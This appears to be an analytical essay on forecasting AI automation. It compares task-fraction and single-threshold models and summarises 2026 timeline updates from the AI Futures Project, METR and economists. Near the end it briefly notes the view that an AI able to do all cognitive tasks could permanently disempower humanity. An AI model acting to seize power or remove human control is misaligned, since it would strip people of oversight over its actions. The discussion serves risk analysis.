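| 95% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times | 8,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The "no substitution" column shows what happens when people move to the remaining work and nothing else changes. The other columns add the benefit of having far more of the automated work done. For example, a laboratory that has automated its programming can run a hundred rough experiments instead of carefully planning one. Davidson's best guess for *r* was −0.5, but he treated the result as an upper limit because a company can't run unlimited copies of an AI. On that basis, automating half of the tasks would multiply output by between 2 and 8.

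The table also shows why a steady rise in automation can look like a threshold. Suppose AI automates another 10 percentage points of the work each year and tasks cannot substitute for one another. Going from 50% to 90% takes four years and raises output from 2 times its original level to 10 times. Output reaches 100 times its original level within another 11 months, and about five weeks later every task is automated and the limit on output disappears. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

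Feedback makes the end steeper still. Take tasks spaced evenly by difficulty that human researchers alone would need ten years to automate, and let the pace of research rise with 1/(1 − *f*). The whole process then takes

10 × ∫₀¹ (1 − *f*) d*f* = 5 years

and the last tenth of the tasks takes only 18 days, compared with a year if AI gave no help. On these assumptions the crossing dates bunch together at the end, however jagged AI was at the start. The calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the computing power that experiments need, both of which slow the real loop.

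### Weak links in the economy

Economists use the same arithmetic to argue that AI's effects could be surprisingly small for a long time. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe tasks as weak links, meaning the scarcest one limits what everyone can produce. Their central assumption corresponds to an *r* of about −2.3.

They first imagine AI doing everything software does now, in unlimited amounts. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and output rises by less than 1%. They then imagine unlimited amounts of all the work people could do remotely by computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output rises by only 18%, assuming the other tasks carry on as before. If the displaced workers all moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive there, the gain would be about 48%. That is still modest for unlimited remote work, because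 a fixed supply of machines and buildings also limits output.

In their simulations of the future, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. When machines improve at the pace of past American business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be under constant growth. When the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. The model is no longer realistic at that point, but infinite income does mark an explosion in growth, which happens only when the last weak links disappear.

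Jones and Tonetti also compare a future in which machines eventually take over every task with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. At the slower pace, the two futures are indistinguishable for 75 years, so nobody could tell from good data on the fraction of tasks automated whether a threshold lay ahead. This result matters more than their dates, which rest on historical rates of automation. They estimated those rates by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a measurement they call "heroic". Leading AI models in 2026 are also improving much faster than past machines did.

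AI may cause harm before it can automate every task. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link is enough to break a chain, so an AI that excels only at software could do great damage by hacking a financial system or a virology laboratory.

### When tasks depend on their neighbours

The bottleneck formula treats every task separately, but tasks within a job often affect one another. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study work in which task qualities multiply, so one bad result lowers the value of the rest. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

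An invented example shows the effect they describe. A job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker gives it, and the job's output is the product of the two qualities. A worker who splits the day evenly produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 0.4, it does that task worse than the worker did, but output rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 because the worker can spend the whole day on the other. To take over the second task as well, the machine would have to match a quality of 1.

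Partial automation has raised the standard AI must meet to replace a worker fully. A worker who concentrates on the tasks AI does badly gets better at them, so the date when AI overtakes the worker on the last remaining task moves later, even as AI does more of the job. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' pay can rise for the same reason. They conclude that averaging AI's ability over an occupation's tasks, as is common, overstates how many people will lose their jobs.

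*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the order of the steps. A person has to check the result when AI does a single step, but if AI does several steps in a row, the person needs to check only the final result. For example, a data scientist might have AI fetch the data, run the analysis and write the report, then check only the report.

This can make automation increase suddenly. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour. Giving a batch of steps to an AI and checking the result takes an hour and a half, however many steps are in the batch. If any step is wrong, the AI repeats the whole batch and the person checks it again. The division of work that takes the person the least time depends on how often the AI gets a step right.

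| AI's success rate per step | Steps given to AI | Expected human hours |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 0 of 10 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 10 of 10 | 9.2 |
| 90% | 10 of 10 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 10 of 10 | 2.5 |

A two-percentage-point improvement takes AI from automating none of the steps to automating all of them, although it saves little time at first. A forecaster who expected the automated fraction to rise smoothly with ability would not predict this jump.

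The position of a weakness matters too. If an AI with a 90% success rate cannot do the last step, the job takes 4.9 hours. If it cannot do the sixth step instead, the chain is split in two and the job takes 5.8 hours. The AI can do 90% of the steps in both cases.

Demirer and colleagues found signs of chaining in real use. AI was more likely to do a given kind of step when it also did the neighbouring steps, and when the steps suited to AI were scattered through a workflow, AI did a smaller share of them. A language model supplied the order of steps for part of the data, but the patterns also appeared in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

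### The AI Futures Model as a hybrid

The AI Futures Model uses both a rising fraction of automated tasks and named milestones. In its first stage, the fraction of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The model combines human and AI labour with an *r* of about −2, and the extra coding speeds up research. This stage ends at the Automated Coder (AC) milestone.

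The second stage concerns research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It ends when AI matches the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third stage, AI improves itself without needing people and reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The AI Futures Project says its conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough.

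The model sets the curve's ceiling at 105% by default, because a curve that only approached 100% would never reach full automation. With the higher ceiling, the curve crosses 100% at a specific level of effective compute, and coding becomes fully automated on a specific date. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The choice matters a great deal because it assumes that every coding task will eventually be automated.

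Kwa's own model doesn't use the milestones. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, allows no substitution between tasks, and lets automation approach 100% without reaching it. He assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026. Automation passed 99% in 2032 in the median simulation, and in most simulations research output was 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. A model that tracks only the fraction of tasks automated can therefore predict enormous effects while people still do part of the work. The 2032 forecast is already old. Kwa chose the model's figures in about 15 hours in February 2026 and deliberately made several of them conservative.

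### From time horizons to uplift

The first version of the AI Futures Model predicted when an automated coder (AC) would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons to the level an AC would need, though nobody knew what that level was. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone would bring AC forward by about six months. Together with new data and a faster estimated trend, it moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

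Forecasters also disagreed about whether each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the one before. According to METR, changing the parameter that controls this could move the arrival of an automated coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. By August the AI Futures Project had concluded that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponded to AC, and it added two other ways to date the milestone, using AI companies' revenue and coding uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred uplift because they were much less uncertain about what level of it would correspond to AC.

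Their simple version tracks uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that AC would arrive at an uplift of 20. The calculation is

5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. It looks like a simple trend in speed, but it is also a task-fraction model. If tasks cannot substitute for one another, uplift equals 1/(1 − *f*), so each uplift corresponds to a fraction of coding automated.

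| Months after August 2026 | Coding uplift | Implied fraction automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 5 | 80% |
| 15 | 9 | 89% |
| 21 | 20 | 95% |

Uplift rises fastest at the end of the forecast, when the fraction of tasks automated is no longer rising as quickly as it did at the start. In the last six months, AI takes over only another 6% of the work, but coding more than doubles in speed.

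Changing one of Kokotajlo's figures at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to his estimates | Time until AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 months |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | 33 months |
| AC needs an uplift of 100 | 33 months |

Multiplying the required uplift by five delays the forecast for AC by only a year, so the forecast isn't very sensitive to the threshold. It is more sensitive to the starting uplift, which is hard to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but a METR study earlier in 2026 found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgment that falls between the survey's latest figure and METR's.

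In a comment to the AI Futures Project, a reader questioned how a speedup could be turned into a threshold for dismissing every programmer. Suppose AI makes programmers 20 times as fast but cannot do one essential part of their work. A company would then lose 95% of its output if it gave up AI, and all of it if it gave up its programmers. Uplift measures only the first loss, whereas AC depends on comparing the two. To deal with this, the full model assumes a shape for the curve and uses it to estimate when AI can do the whole range of coding tasks. Evidence about speed can therefore help predict replacement only if the assumed curve is right in the part that nobody has observed yet.

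Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead also gave overall forecasts for AC in August, assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

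Lifland and Halstead nearly agreed about how soon AC could arrive, but their 90% dates were four decades apart. Lifland allowed for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead worried about jaggedness in particular, because AI's judgment and alignment might improve more slowly than its technical skill and come to limit how much AI can help.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected SAR to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

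The largest single cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They made new forecasts for SAR in several ways.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7-times speedup | February 2027 |
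| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Apply a simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of the methods draw on evidence from one company, so their agreement means less than it would if their evidence were independent. The earliest date is the least reliable. It comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model, and it moves later if the simulations must also match a much smaller speedup in May. Because the model gave the observed speedup a chance of less than one in 25, it may also be wrong about what happens next. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

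Still, the episode is good evidence for tracking partial automation. The forecasters changed their minds because of an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research, even though no milestone had arrived between August and November. A model with a single arrival date doesn't include that speedup.

### What the fraction takes for granted

Jaggedness makes the fraction of tasks automated useful to know but hard to measure, because someone has to write the list of tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes dividing a task whenever AI would probably automate its parts at very different times. This is a sensible rule for describing jagged abilities, but it requires forecasting the order of automation before writing the list.

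The tasks also need weights. If AI can do 54 of 60 research tasks, it has automated 90% of the list. But if the other six take half of a researcher's week, research goes only twice as fast, not ten times. Davidson's weights come from the 2020 economy, and the value of a task changes once machines can do it cheaply.

New tasks also appear. If AI takes over 90% of a job but checking its work takes a tenth of the original hours, the speedup falls from 10 times to 5. Epoch AI notes that old tasks can also vanish, because AI systems may not need to write each other memos as human researchers do. Jones and Tonetti avoid the problem of a changing task list by keeping the list fixed and treating inventions as new ways to do the same tasks. They admit that adding tasks to a model with weak links could reduce output, even though new products usually increase it.

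The formula makes the strong assumption that people move to the remaining work. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) points out that most economic models let workers shift their effort freely, although jobs bundle tasks that a worker cannot trade away. A salesperson whose paperwork is automated can't hold ten times as many meetings if the clients have no time for them. If nobody can shift effort and the tasks cannot substitute for one another, automating 90% of the work produces no gain.

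Most of these models also put all tasks on a single scale of effective compute. Some tasks require more than others, so the models capture how AI becomes able to do different tasks at different times. But two systems with the same effective compute can do exactly the same tasks, so every system is assumed to gain abilities in the same order. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 nearly tie on the ECI but differ widely on Epoch's own work, which suggests that real systems do not all follow the same order.

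The largest difficulty with these models is predicting output when nearly all tasks are automated. If tasks cannot substitute for one another, automating 98% of them multiplies output by 50, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. No one can measure the fraction of research that AI can do to within one percentage point, and Kwa's estimate for January 2026 spanned 25 points. An error that size does little harm at low levels of automation, where it changes the predicted speedup from 1.3 to 2, but it makes the prediction almost worthless near full automation.

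When AI capabilities are jagged, task-fraction models are more useful than single-threshold models for describing the years in which AI does part of the work and for estimating how much faster research or production will go. They have much less of an advantage in predicting when full automation will arrive, because that requires estimating how difficult the hardest tasks are, as a single-threshold forecast also does.

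### What depends on full replacement

Some consequences do depend on AI taking over the last task. As long as people have to do 1% of the research and nothing can substitute for it, research labour can grow to at most 100 times its original level unless the company hires more people. Once AI does all the research, research labour grows with the number of AI systems the company can run, and those systems can design better successors. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth explodes if AI takes over every task, and otherwise eventually slows to the rate at which people improve.

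The difference between automating 99% of tasks and automating all of them is smaller in AI research than the algebra suggests. Experiments still need computing power after all the researchers' work is automated, so computing power becomes the bottleneck. Most of Kwa's simulations also reach hundreds of times today's research output without full automation, so a company at 99% might already be moving too fast for anyone to supervise.

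Practical obstacles to using AI for part of a job give the threshold view better support. Davidson notes that firms usually have to redesign jobs before they can automate some of the tasks in them. If redesign is expensive, an employer may make little use of an AI that can handle 80% of a job, then adopt a drop-in remote worker as soon as one is available. The effects would then appear close to the threshold even though the abilities developed gradually. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have not waited for a drop-in worker, but they build the tools and work mostly in code, so other employers may find partial automation much harder.

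Control over AI may also change once AI replaces people entirely, because people who do an essential 1% of the work can still refuse to do it. Davidson thinks that by the time AI can do all cognitive tasks, it very likely could permanently disempower humanity if it wanted to. Whether people still do that last 1% would matter to a government deciding when to require human approval, or a company deciding whether it can manage without its research staff.

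Each of these thresholds covers a different set of tasks. An AI company could fully automate its research with systems that are very bad at selling insurance or running a kindergarten. Those weaknesses would not delay SAR, but they would delay TED-AI if the tasks count as cognitive.
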